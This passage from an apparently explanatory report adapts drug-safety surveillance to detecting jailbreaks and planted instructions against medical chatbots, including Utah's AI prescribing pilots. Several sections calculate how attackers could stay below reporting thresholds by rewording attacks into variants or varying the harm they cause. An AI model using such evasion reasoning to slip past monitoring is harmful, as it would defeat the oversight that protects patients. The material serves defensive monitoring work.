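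Like any comparison with the past, the test can detect an attack that affects every version at once, but it depends on the expected count being right. If the expected count were 6 instead of 4, the ratio for 11 cases would be only 1.67. Replacing the classifier halfway through would also change how many cases reach the reviewers, so the operator would have to work out a new expected count or run the new classifier on old conversations.

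### Monitoring in hospitals

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has designed a system called VAMOS to monitor all of its AI tools. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team held nine design sessions with clinicians, managers and technical staff, made a working version, and interviewed eight more people about it. The team includes Embi, who proposed algorithmovigilance. VAMOS has dashboards for the whole hospital and a page for each model.

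VAMOS is meant to show staff when an algorithm's performance is getting worse, which would help with an attack that lowered the quality of many answers. An attack on six patients would barely move a performance chart, although six similar dangerous answers should be enough to start an investigation. The design study covered what users need from such a system and reports no attacks or injuries that the system has found.

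Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that hospitals should group language models' tasks by the ability they depend on and monitor each ability across the hospital, rather than monitoring one task at a time. These abilities include the safety guardrails. An older medical algorithm does one job, such as predicting sepsis, and tends to get worse as the patients change. A language model may summarise notes, answer patients and translate instructions, and a weakness in one of these jobs may affect the others.

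Their hypothetical hospital uses a model to summarise admissions, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each type of document, but too rarely to mean much. Pooling the cases reveals that the model omits things when its input is too long. If each task had 2 expected omissions and 5 observed ones, the sequential test would give a ratio of 1.58 for each, well short of the critical value. Together, the three tasks would have 6 expected omissions, 15 observed ones and a ratio of 4.74.

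Pooling would work the same way for a jailbreak that succeeded a few times in several hospital applications. Kellogg and colleagues also imagine an unusual fragment of text, repeated many times in one patient's notes, that makes the model use biased language. In their example, staff reproduce the fault in tests and add an input filter to every summarising task. Kellogg and colleagues present the fault as an accident, but a planted instruction could look much the same in the logs, and the same response would be sensible.

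For routine monitoring, Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen the outputs and that people review the ones it flags. This keeps the cost down, but it omits the random sample of unflagged conversations needed to estimate how many harmful answers the screen misses. They do say that the screening model needs its own validation and continuing oversight.

They also note that staff may write their own prompts for private use and never tell the hospital, so the count of conversations would miss these in both the numerator and the denominator. In the longer term, they propose that hospitals log their use of language models in a standard format and compare results without sharing patient data or models, which is similar to how Sentinel works. This might reveal an attack that reached two patients in each of 20 hospitals.

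### Who holds the logs

Conversations about health can reveal a pregnancy, an addiction or a plan to stop treatment, so there are good reasons to limit who reads them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes one way to do this. A language model summarises conversations, groups similar ones and removes private details, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This works well for learning what people commonly ask about. But the minimum size protects privacy by discarding rare topics, which could include an attack that reached a dozen patients. A separate search for dangerous answers, with tighter control over who reads the results, would be better for finding such attacks.

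Utah's agreements with companies that use AI to prescribe medicines show how a regulator can set such limits. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which Utah made with the acne-treatment company Nolla Health, forbids the company from selling users' data. The company may send records to state-approved auditors, but it must remove identifying details from individual patients' records. These auditors could count the harmful answers but would struggle to find out what happened to the patients. The agreement also lets patients direct the company to share their data with someone they choose, so a study of willing patients would still be possible.

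The more serious problem is that the operator has an interest in the result. It chooses the classifier, sets the threshold for a flag and often employs the reviewers. If it raised the threshold and flags fell from 1,100 a month to 300, its chart would show a steep improvement even though the chatbot hadn't changed. This could happen without dishonesty, because an engineer tired of false alarms would have a good reason to raise the threshold.

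Liability gives a company a reason to prevent injuries, but also a reason not to look too hard for ones nobody has noticed. Under its agreement, Nolla may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Doctronic's public terms excluded liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the prescribing pilot.

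An outside body could reduce the conflict of interest without holding all the logs. It could choose the random sample itself, have its own clinicians read it, and require the operator to announce any change to the classifier. It could also insert test conversations it knew to be dangerous and count how many the operator's monitoring caught.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's pilots are unusual because the companies know who their patients are and how many they have. Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and offers prescription renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 drugs, excluding injections and controlled substances. Patients verify their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks a national prescription database. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added pilots in October for acne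 prescriptions, for refills and for pelvic-floor therapy plans.

The acne pilot is Nolla Health's, and it is the one that lets AI issue a first prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives its stages, which are similar to those in Doctronic's draft agreement:

| When physicians check | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Every prescription for the first 100 patients, by two physicians |
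| After it goes out | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Every case, for up to 500 patients |
| Later | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's second stage differently, as a check of only 10% of cases. If so, a physician would read the renewals of about 100 patients in that stage rather than 1,000.

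The state has published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed these cases, and at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

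The 97% is less reassuring than it looks. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the approval rate but could not catch renewals that the first had wrongly approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although Fierce Healthcare says the state has begun an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient or an attacker had got false information into that record, even a careful physician could wrongly agree with the AI.

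After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. By Doctronic's own analysis, cases where the AI and the physicians disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But the draft agreement requires Doctronic to report only complaints it receives and bad outcomes of which it "becomes aware", so the pilot still relies largely on spontaneous reports to find bad outcomes. Unlike users of a general chatbot, though, every patient in the pilot is told how to complain to the state directly.

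Critics doubt the state is checking enough for itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the paper, "Mostly they're accepting the company's word on good faith." The head of Utah's medical licensing board said he learned of the pilot from the news. However, Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the drug list before launch, and the office has since set up a working group with the board.

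The office changed the pilot in response to clinical concerns. In its May memorandum, it recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery before each renewal. It also called for laboratory tests for patients taking some of the blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone. This seems inconsistent with its statement in the same document that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

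The memorandum mainly addressed whether Doctronic must be able to see a patient's full health record. The office decided to encourage but not require this, because 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider and a strict rule could exclude them. Access to the record would also help with monitoring, since a later hospital admission might appear there. Patients who declined to share it would be harder to follow, and they may differ from the others in ways that affect their risk. The office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" in who uses the service.

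Pharmacies offer another way to follow these patients. According to Doctronic's proposal, pharmacists will see a label on every AI renewal. If that label also reached insurance records, researchers could compare hospital admissions after AI renewals with admissions after renewals by doctors, much as Sentinel compares drugs. The two groups of patients would still differ somewhat in health, but the study would not depend on anyone suspecting that the AI had caused harm.

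### How little 100 patients can show

If none of Nolla's first 100 patients has a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, which suggests it had no more than 250 patients if it followed the draft agreement. With no injuries among 250 patients, the rate could be as high as 1.2%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 patients without an injury. These limits assume that the company hears about every injury. If it heard about only half, the limit for 100 patients would be about 6%.

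Even those figures apply to the AI and the physicians together, because in both companies' first stages a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. The prescriptions that physicians stopped or questioned are therefore more informative about what will happen once the AI acts alone than an absence of injuries, which is weak evidence at that point.

Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events before it can move to the next stage. A system whose true agreement rate was 92% would have an 18% chance of meeting the agreement target over 100 prescriptions. A failure rate measured in one stage also may not apply to the next, because companies change their software. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the early patients will have used a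 more cautious version than the later ones.

### Why ordinary use reveals little about attacks

None of the limits above apply to attacks, because the denominator should be the number of attacked conversations. Suppose attackers interfere with one conversation in 5,000, as in the example at the start of this section. If each of Nolla's first 100 patients has one conversation, there is a 98% chance that none of them involves an attack. For 1,250 Doctronic patients, the chance would still be 78%. A pilot with no attacks would look equally safe with excellent safeguards or with none.

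Reviewing a sample would usually miss the few attacks that occur. If physicians read 5–10% of renewals at random, they have a 90–95% chance of missing a single manipulated renewal. If there were ten, they would have a 40–65% chance of reading at least one. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every interaction, which would help if someone measures how many known attacks it catches.

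Utah's status page illustrates the difference between the two denominators. It says an outside security test found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage", but that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. This distinction is reasonable when users deliberately jailbreak the system themselves, because a typical user won't try. It is less reassuring when a third party tampers with the input, because the victim is then a typical user. The renewal system probably has fewer inputs that outsiders can tamper with than a chatbot that browses the web, because it relies on the patient's answers, the photograph and the prescription database.

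Deliberate testing can supply the missing denominator. Mindgard found flaws in Doctronic's public chatbot without involving any patients. If testers made 300 separate attempts against the renewal system and all of them failed, the rule of three would put the success rate of that kind of attack below about 1%, which thousands of ordinary refills could not establish.

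## Attackers who change their methods

Three hundred failed test attacks are evidence only about the kind of attack tested, and attackers can switch to another kind. An ordinary medicine causes harm at about the same rate whether or not anyone is monitoring it, so regulators can wait for reports to build up. But someone attacking a chatbot can stop, reword the attack or move to another product before enough reports arrive.

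Attackers can change their methods without knowing about the monitoring. If a filter starts blocking one wording, people try others until something works.

### Waiting for the third report

Suppose 6% of the injuries from an attack are reported, which is about the median rate for drug reactions, and a signal needs at least three reports. On average, 3 ÷ 0.06 = 50 people will have been hurt by the time the third report arrives. The regulator would have to wait for 88 injuries to have a 90% chance of receiving three reports.

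If the attacker abandons the method after 30 injuries, the regulator can expect only 1.8 reports. The chance of getting at least three is 1 minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

1 − 0.94³⁰ − (30 × 0.06 × 0.94²⁹) − (435 × 0.06² × 0.94²⁸) = 0.27

Suppose the same 30 injuries come from ten variants of the attack, three injuries each, and coders give each variant its own code. A variant reaches three reports only if all three of its injuries are reported. The chance of that is 0.06³, or about 1 in 4,600. The chance that at least one of the ten variants reaches three reports is about 0.2%.

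Doubling the reporting rate to 12% would raise the first figure from 27% to 72%, but the second only to 1.7%. Better reporting therefore helps a lot against a single attack, but hardly at all if the database splits it into small pieces.

### Counting injuries instead of techniques

Patients report what happened to them, but they do not know which of ten hidden instructions produced the answer. If coders classify reports by the dangerous advice or the injury, all ten variants fall into one category and the chance of three reports returns to 27%. The record should still have a separate field for the technique, which investigators can fill in later.

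An attacker could defeat this by changing the harm as well as the method. If the 30 injuries were split equally between two kinds of harm, the chance that either would reach three reports would be 11%, and with three kinds it would be about 6%. But most attackers probably want something in particular. A user looking for an opioid dose doesn't want advice about ginseng, and someone who plants text to sell a supplement needs the chatbot to recommend that supplement. An attacker who only wants to cause injuries or embarrass a company can vary the harm more freely.

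Pooling also combines reports caused by the attack with reports of the chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Suppose the category normally gets four reports a quarter. Three reports would then not suggest an attack, and the regulator would need at least nine to pass a single 5% test. With the 30 injuries, it would have only about a 13% chance of getting at least nine. An attack that causes a common harm can therefore stay hidden even if the attacker never changes methods.

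### The reformulation of OxyContin

Regulators have experience with people who adapt, mostly from drugs of abuse. OxyContin, a brand of the opioid oxycodone, releases its dose over 12 hours, but people who misused it could crush the original tablet to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced that tablet with one that was much harder to crush or dissolve.

The 2010 reformulation of OxyContin reduced misuse, as intended. In a national survey, misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same years. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states to test whether the two changes were connected. Heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the new tablet drove people to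 heroin. Before 2010, the level and trend of heroin deaths had been nearly the same in high-misuse and low-misuse states. Extrapolating to the whole country, they estimated that the reformulation might explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical test on monthly deaths to find the month when the trend most likely changed. The result was September 2010, the month after OxyContin was reformulated. They found no fall in heroin and opioid deaths combined, because a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented.

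In a survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, Cicero and Ellis asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded to the new tablet. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that group had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs. Some users shared ways around the new tablet online, but Cicero and Ellis thought these took too much effort for most people.

The size of the reformulation's effect is disputed. In *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia between 2005 and 2020. The shift to illegal opioids fitted better with the 2011 peak in the number of prescription opioid tablets shipped to the state than with the reformulation a year earlier. Most of those tablets were not OxyContin. However, when they measured shipments by total strength instead,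 the peak came in late 2012, and it fitted worse than the reformulation in the models that allowed six months for an effect. The study covers only one state, and the rival dates are close together. Under either explanation, people turned to illegal opioids as prescription opioids became harder to get or misuse.

A chatbot patch could produce the same misleading success. Suppose a developer blocks the wordings that people use to get opioid doses, and reports about that chatbot fall by 40%. If the users have moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, the number of overdoses may not have changed, and a regulator who tracked only the patched chatbot would miss this. The comparison with OxyContin is limited because many OxyContin users were addicted, whereas someone who is only curious about a dose may give up when a chatbot refuses. It also applies poorly to planted instructions, where the attacker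 and the patient are different people.

### Banned drugs and their replacements

Sellers of illegal drugs adapt by changing the molecule. When a government bans a compound by name, chemists can make a slightly different one that the law doesn't cover. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, followed this process in deaths that coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland reported to a national programme between 2007 and 2022. Their counts for synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that imitate cannabis, include these four compounds:

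| Detections in deaths | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-ADB | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| All synthetic cannabinoids | 69 | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

China, where much of the supply came from, banned 5F-ADB in 2018. Detections of the compound fell by 90% in a year, but the bottom row shows that other compounds soon made up the difference. An analyst who tracked only 5F-ADB would have called the ban a success. *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic* describes a similar shift, in which seizures of MDMB-4en-PINACA rose in 2020 after two similar compounds came under international control.

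Deaths involving synthetic cannabinoids fell sharply only after May 2021, when China banned many families of these drugs by their general structure. Britain's 2016 ban on selling nearly all of them had little visible effect on the deaths. Rock and colleagues conclude that controls work best in the country that makes the drugs.

Rock and colleagues' study is descriptive, with no formal statistical tests, and other changes in the market may have contributed. Laboratories also find only the compounds they test for. Rock and colleagues reply that a compound which disappears from the data must already have been on the laboratories' lists. This is a good answer for the old compounds, but it doesn't rule out new ones that weren't being tested for yet. Three of the 14 detections in 2022 were of compounds outside China's ban.

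A ban on a whole class of drugs can also push producers elsewhere. The *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), describes signs that production of synthetic cannabinoids has moved from China to Europe. Since 2019, opioids called nitazenes have largely replaced fentanyl derivatives in Europe. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and another opioid family, the orphines, may now take their place. Five EU countries linked 18 deaths to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026. At the end of 2025 the agency was monitoring 1,050 new substances, 50 of them first reported that year, and it warns that small local trends may escape early detection.

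Blocking one wording of a chatbot jailbreak is like banning one compound. Correcting the weakness that many wordings exploit is closer to China's 2021 ban. Correcting it in the underlying model is closer to acting at the source, because every application that uses the model can benefit. The drug record suggests that such a fix would be far more effective than a long list of blocked phrases, but that attackers would eventually look for a different weakness.

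### Falsified medicines

Victims of falsified medicines, like victims of planted instructions, think the product is genuine. Pozsgai, Szűcs and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of pharmacovigilance databases for spontaneous reports of adverse drug reactions*, searched the American and European drug databases for reports with codes such as "product counterfeit" and "suspected product tampering". They found 5,253 American reports, about one in every 4,600 reports, and 1,049 European ones. The American reports included 183 deaths.

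They then treated the counterfeit codes as the event and screened for drugs that appeared with them unusually often, which produced 138 signals in the American data. Sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, had a proportional reporting ratio of 13, and oxycodone had one of 2.5. Ordinary disproportionality methods can point to products that criminals imitate if someone suspects a fake and reports it. Adding a code for "suspected tampering" alongside the code for the advice itself could do the same for chatbots.

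Consumers sent about 74% of the American reports, which is encouraging for a system that would depend on patients. But a person who buys fake tablets may notice odd packaging or that the medicine doesn't work, while a manipulated chatbot answer looks like any other. These counts also don't show how common falsified medicines are. Pisani, Hasnida and colleagues (2021) note in *Substandard and Falsified Medicines* that no country has measured the problem across its whole market, partly because testing is expensive.

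Testing can detect a fake medicine even if no patient suspects one. EUDA reports that ten countries detected more than 50,000 tablets containing nitazenes, including fake medicines, in 2024, compared with 23,000 in 2023 and 380 in 2022. The fakes usually imitate prescription drugs, particularly oxycodone, so a patient poisoned by one might well name the wrong drug in a report.

### What drug surveillance added

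Agencies that monitor drug misuse supplement spontaneous reports with other data. The American RADARS system uses what *Abuse and Diversion of Immediate Release Opioid Analgesics* calls a "mosaic" of sources, including calls to poison centres, police investigations of diverted medicines and surveys of people entering treatment. *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER*, a study of another opioid designed to resist tampering, also used street prices and posts on the web. EUDA supports work on wastewater, hospital emergencies, residues in used syringes and services that test people's drugs before they take them.

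| Source | What it adds for drugs | Nearest equivalent for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Poison centres | Recent cases, taken by staff who ask what the caller swallowed | The same staff asking where the caller got the dose |
| Surveys at treatment centres | Accounts from people unlikely to file a report | Questions about advice from chatbots, including answers they first refused to give |
| Web monitoring | Early talk of new products and practices | Public discussion of new attacks |
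| Drug checking and syringe residues | The contents of a product, even if nobody was hurt | Tests of suspicious web pages and answers on a copy of the chatbot |
| Wastewater | Use across a city, including by people who never seek help | Searches of the operator's conversation logs |

Poison centres would be the easiest place to start, because they already take the calls and would only need to add one question about chatbot use. The answers would cover every chatbot, so they could show whether people had moved from a patched product to another one.

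Some of these sources are also faster than official statistics. *Impact of lab-based drug checking services on syringe service program engagement* reports that toxicology results from Maryland's medical examiner commonly took at least three months to reach the public. Drug checking can identify a dangerous batch while people are still buying it. A laboratory that tested suspicious pages could likewise find a planted instruction before anyone followed the chatbot's advice.

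RADARS also has denominators for calculating rates of misuse. In the Xtampza study's three-year period, American pharmacies dispensed about 604,000 prescriptions for Xtampza and 7.67 million for OxyContin. If the two drugs were misused at the same rate per prescription, OxyContin would have nearly 13 times as many cases. A public health authority owns RADARS, and drug companies pay for it through subscriptions. The same arrangement could suit chatbots if the subscribing companies had no say in the results.

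### False reports and missing reports

Attackers could also target the reporting system. A competitor, an investor betting against the company or an angry customer might send false reports to make a chatbot look dangerous, and it would not take many. In the earlier example of a version with 6 dosing reports and 1,182 others, the reporting odds ratio was 1.01. Six false dosing reports would raise it to 2.02, with the lower end of the interval at 1.1, which would put the version over the threshold.

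There is little evidence of deliberately faked reports in drug-safety databases, but organised reporting can distort them, as the lawyers' reports about an HIV drug did. Two FDA officials wrote in 2019 that reports linked to lawsuits can affect signal detection (Brennan, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*, 2019). Such reports can do this even if they are honest.

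Fake chatbot reports are easier to detect because an investigator can check them against the conversation log. Someone could jailbreak the chatbot and then claim to have asked an honest question, but the log would show what they typed. However, the accused company usually holds the log and could dismiss a true report as fake, which is another reason for an independent investigator to read it.

Sending fake reports is an inefficient way to hide a signal. For the version with 18 dosing reports and a ratio of 3.03, someone would need to add roughly 1,000 harmless complaints to bring the lower end of the interval below 1. Copied complaints might also attract attention, since databases are already checked for duplicates. The World Health Organization's database holds 44 million reports, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, so software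 has to do much of the checking.

Withholding reports is much easier, and a manufacturer has done it. An investigation described by the FDA (2003) found that EVT had failed to file 2,628 reports about its Ancure device, used to repair weakened arteries, or about one for every three devices sold. The missing reports included reports of 12 deaths and 57 emergencies in which a surgeon had to switch to a more invasive operation. Prosecutors charged the company with ten felonies.

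Late reporting can also hide a signal. Brennan (2016), in *Regulatory Misconduct*, describes a newspaper investigation which found that the FDA had accepted late reports from device companies covering hundreds of thousands of incidents. A report that arrives months late may be useless for stopping an attack that lasts only a few weeks. Regulators could compare a chatbot company's reports with complaints to poison centres, hospitals and consumer groups. Repeated complaints about a product whose maker reported nothing would justify an inspection.

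### Publishing signals during an attack

The FDA's new system publishes drug reports in real time, which helps patients and doctors learn of a danger sooner. Publishing reports of harm from a chatbot under attack in the same way would help the attacker. He could see that someone had noticed his method and abandon it before investigators had enough cases to trace. If no reports appeared, that would suggest his current method was working unnoticed.

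False reports make fast publication riskier. The law firm Reed Smith notes that users of the FDA's dashboard must first accept a warning that reports may be inaccurate or unverified. A journalist or a worried patient may still read six fake reports as six injuries, and a news story about them may prompt more reports before a reviewer removes the fake ones.

Secrecy can also harm patients. If one person a day is being hurt, delaying a warning for a month while the developer investigates could mean 30 more injuries. After a basic check that the conversation happened, the regulator could quickly name the product and the medicine and tell patients what to do if they had followed the advice. It could withhold the attacker's wording until the developer had a working fix.

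The warning would still alert the attacker that something had gone wrong. That seems acceptable if the danger is serious, since an attacker who is scared off at least stops hurting people by that method. To limit the damage to the investigation, investigators can copy the logs and any suspicious pages before the warning appears.

### Patches and recalls

A drug recall has to reach wholesalers, pharmacies and patients, and some patients will never hear of it. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user within hours. Purdue replaced its old OxyContin tablets unusually quickly for a drug. Evans and colleagues report that it stopped shipping them on 5 August 2010 and began shipping the new ones four days later, with no public notice. Even so, pharmacies and patients would still have had old tablets.

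A hospital that runs its own copy of a model may install a patch weeks after its release, and people who have downloaded a model may never install it. A patch also doesn't help someone who has already read a chatbot's bad advice. A man who replaced his diabetes tablets with ginseng will go on taking ginseng after the chatbot is patched. To tell such patients to stop, as a recall notice does, the developer would have to search its logs for similar answers and contact the people who received them.

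Faster patching is also less valuable than it seems if detection is slow. Suppose an attack injures one person a day and the regulator acts on the third report. If 6% of injuries are reported, the third report arrives after 50 days on average. Patching in one day instead of two weeks would prevent 13 injuries. Doubling the reporting rate would halve the wait for the third report and prevent 25.

Someone then has to check that the patch works. Doctronic's support desk marked Mindgard's complaint as resolved, but Mindgard says the flaws remained. A better check would start by replaying the original conversation on the patched version. Independent testers should then try related attacks that the developer has not seen, because a developer could block the exact text it was sent and leave the weakness in place. These attacks should also differ from one another, because repeating one 300 times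 would be weak evidence about the others.

The testers should also ask ordinary medical questions, because a patch that makes the chatbot refuse them replaces one harm with another. The reformulated OxyContin still relieved pain in patients who took it as directed, and a patched chatbot should still tell a parent the right dose of paracetamol.

A patch that passes these tests may not last. The next version of the model may lack the fix, so developers should rerun old attacks before each release. Attackers may also find a new method, which rerunning the old ones would miss. The regulator therefore has to keep watching for the injury across all chatbots, and a short period without reports is weak evidence that the injuries have stopped. If an attack had been producing three reports a quarter and the patch prevented only half of the injuries, there would still be a 22% chance of a quarter with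 no reports.

The full effect of reformulating OxyContin took much longer than a quarter to appear. Early studies found that total overdose deaths had stayed roughly the same. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison between states to 2017. Deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl had begun to rise faster in the most affected states from 2013, three years after the reformulation. Cocaine deaths followed a similar pattern, mostly in cases that also involved synthetic opioids. By 2017, each additional 0.23 percentage points of OxyContin misuse before the reformulation (one standard deviation) was associated with 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people. Powell and Pacula attribute the increase to the growth of the illegal market after OxyContin users moved into it, and to sellers who then mixed fentanyl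 into other drugs. A study would have missed most of these deaths if it had stopped in 2013, and nearly all of them if it had counted only deaths from OxyContin.
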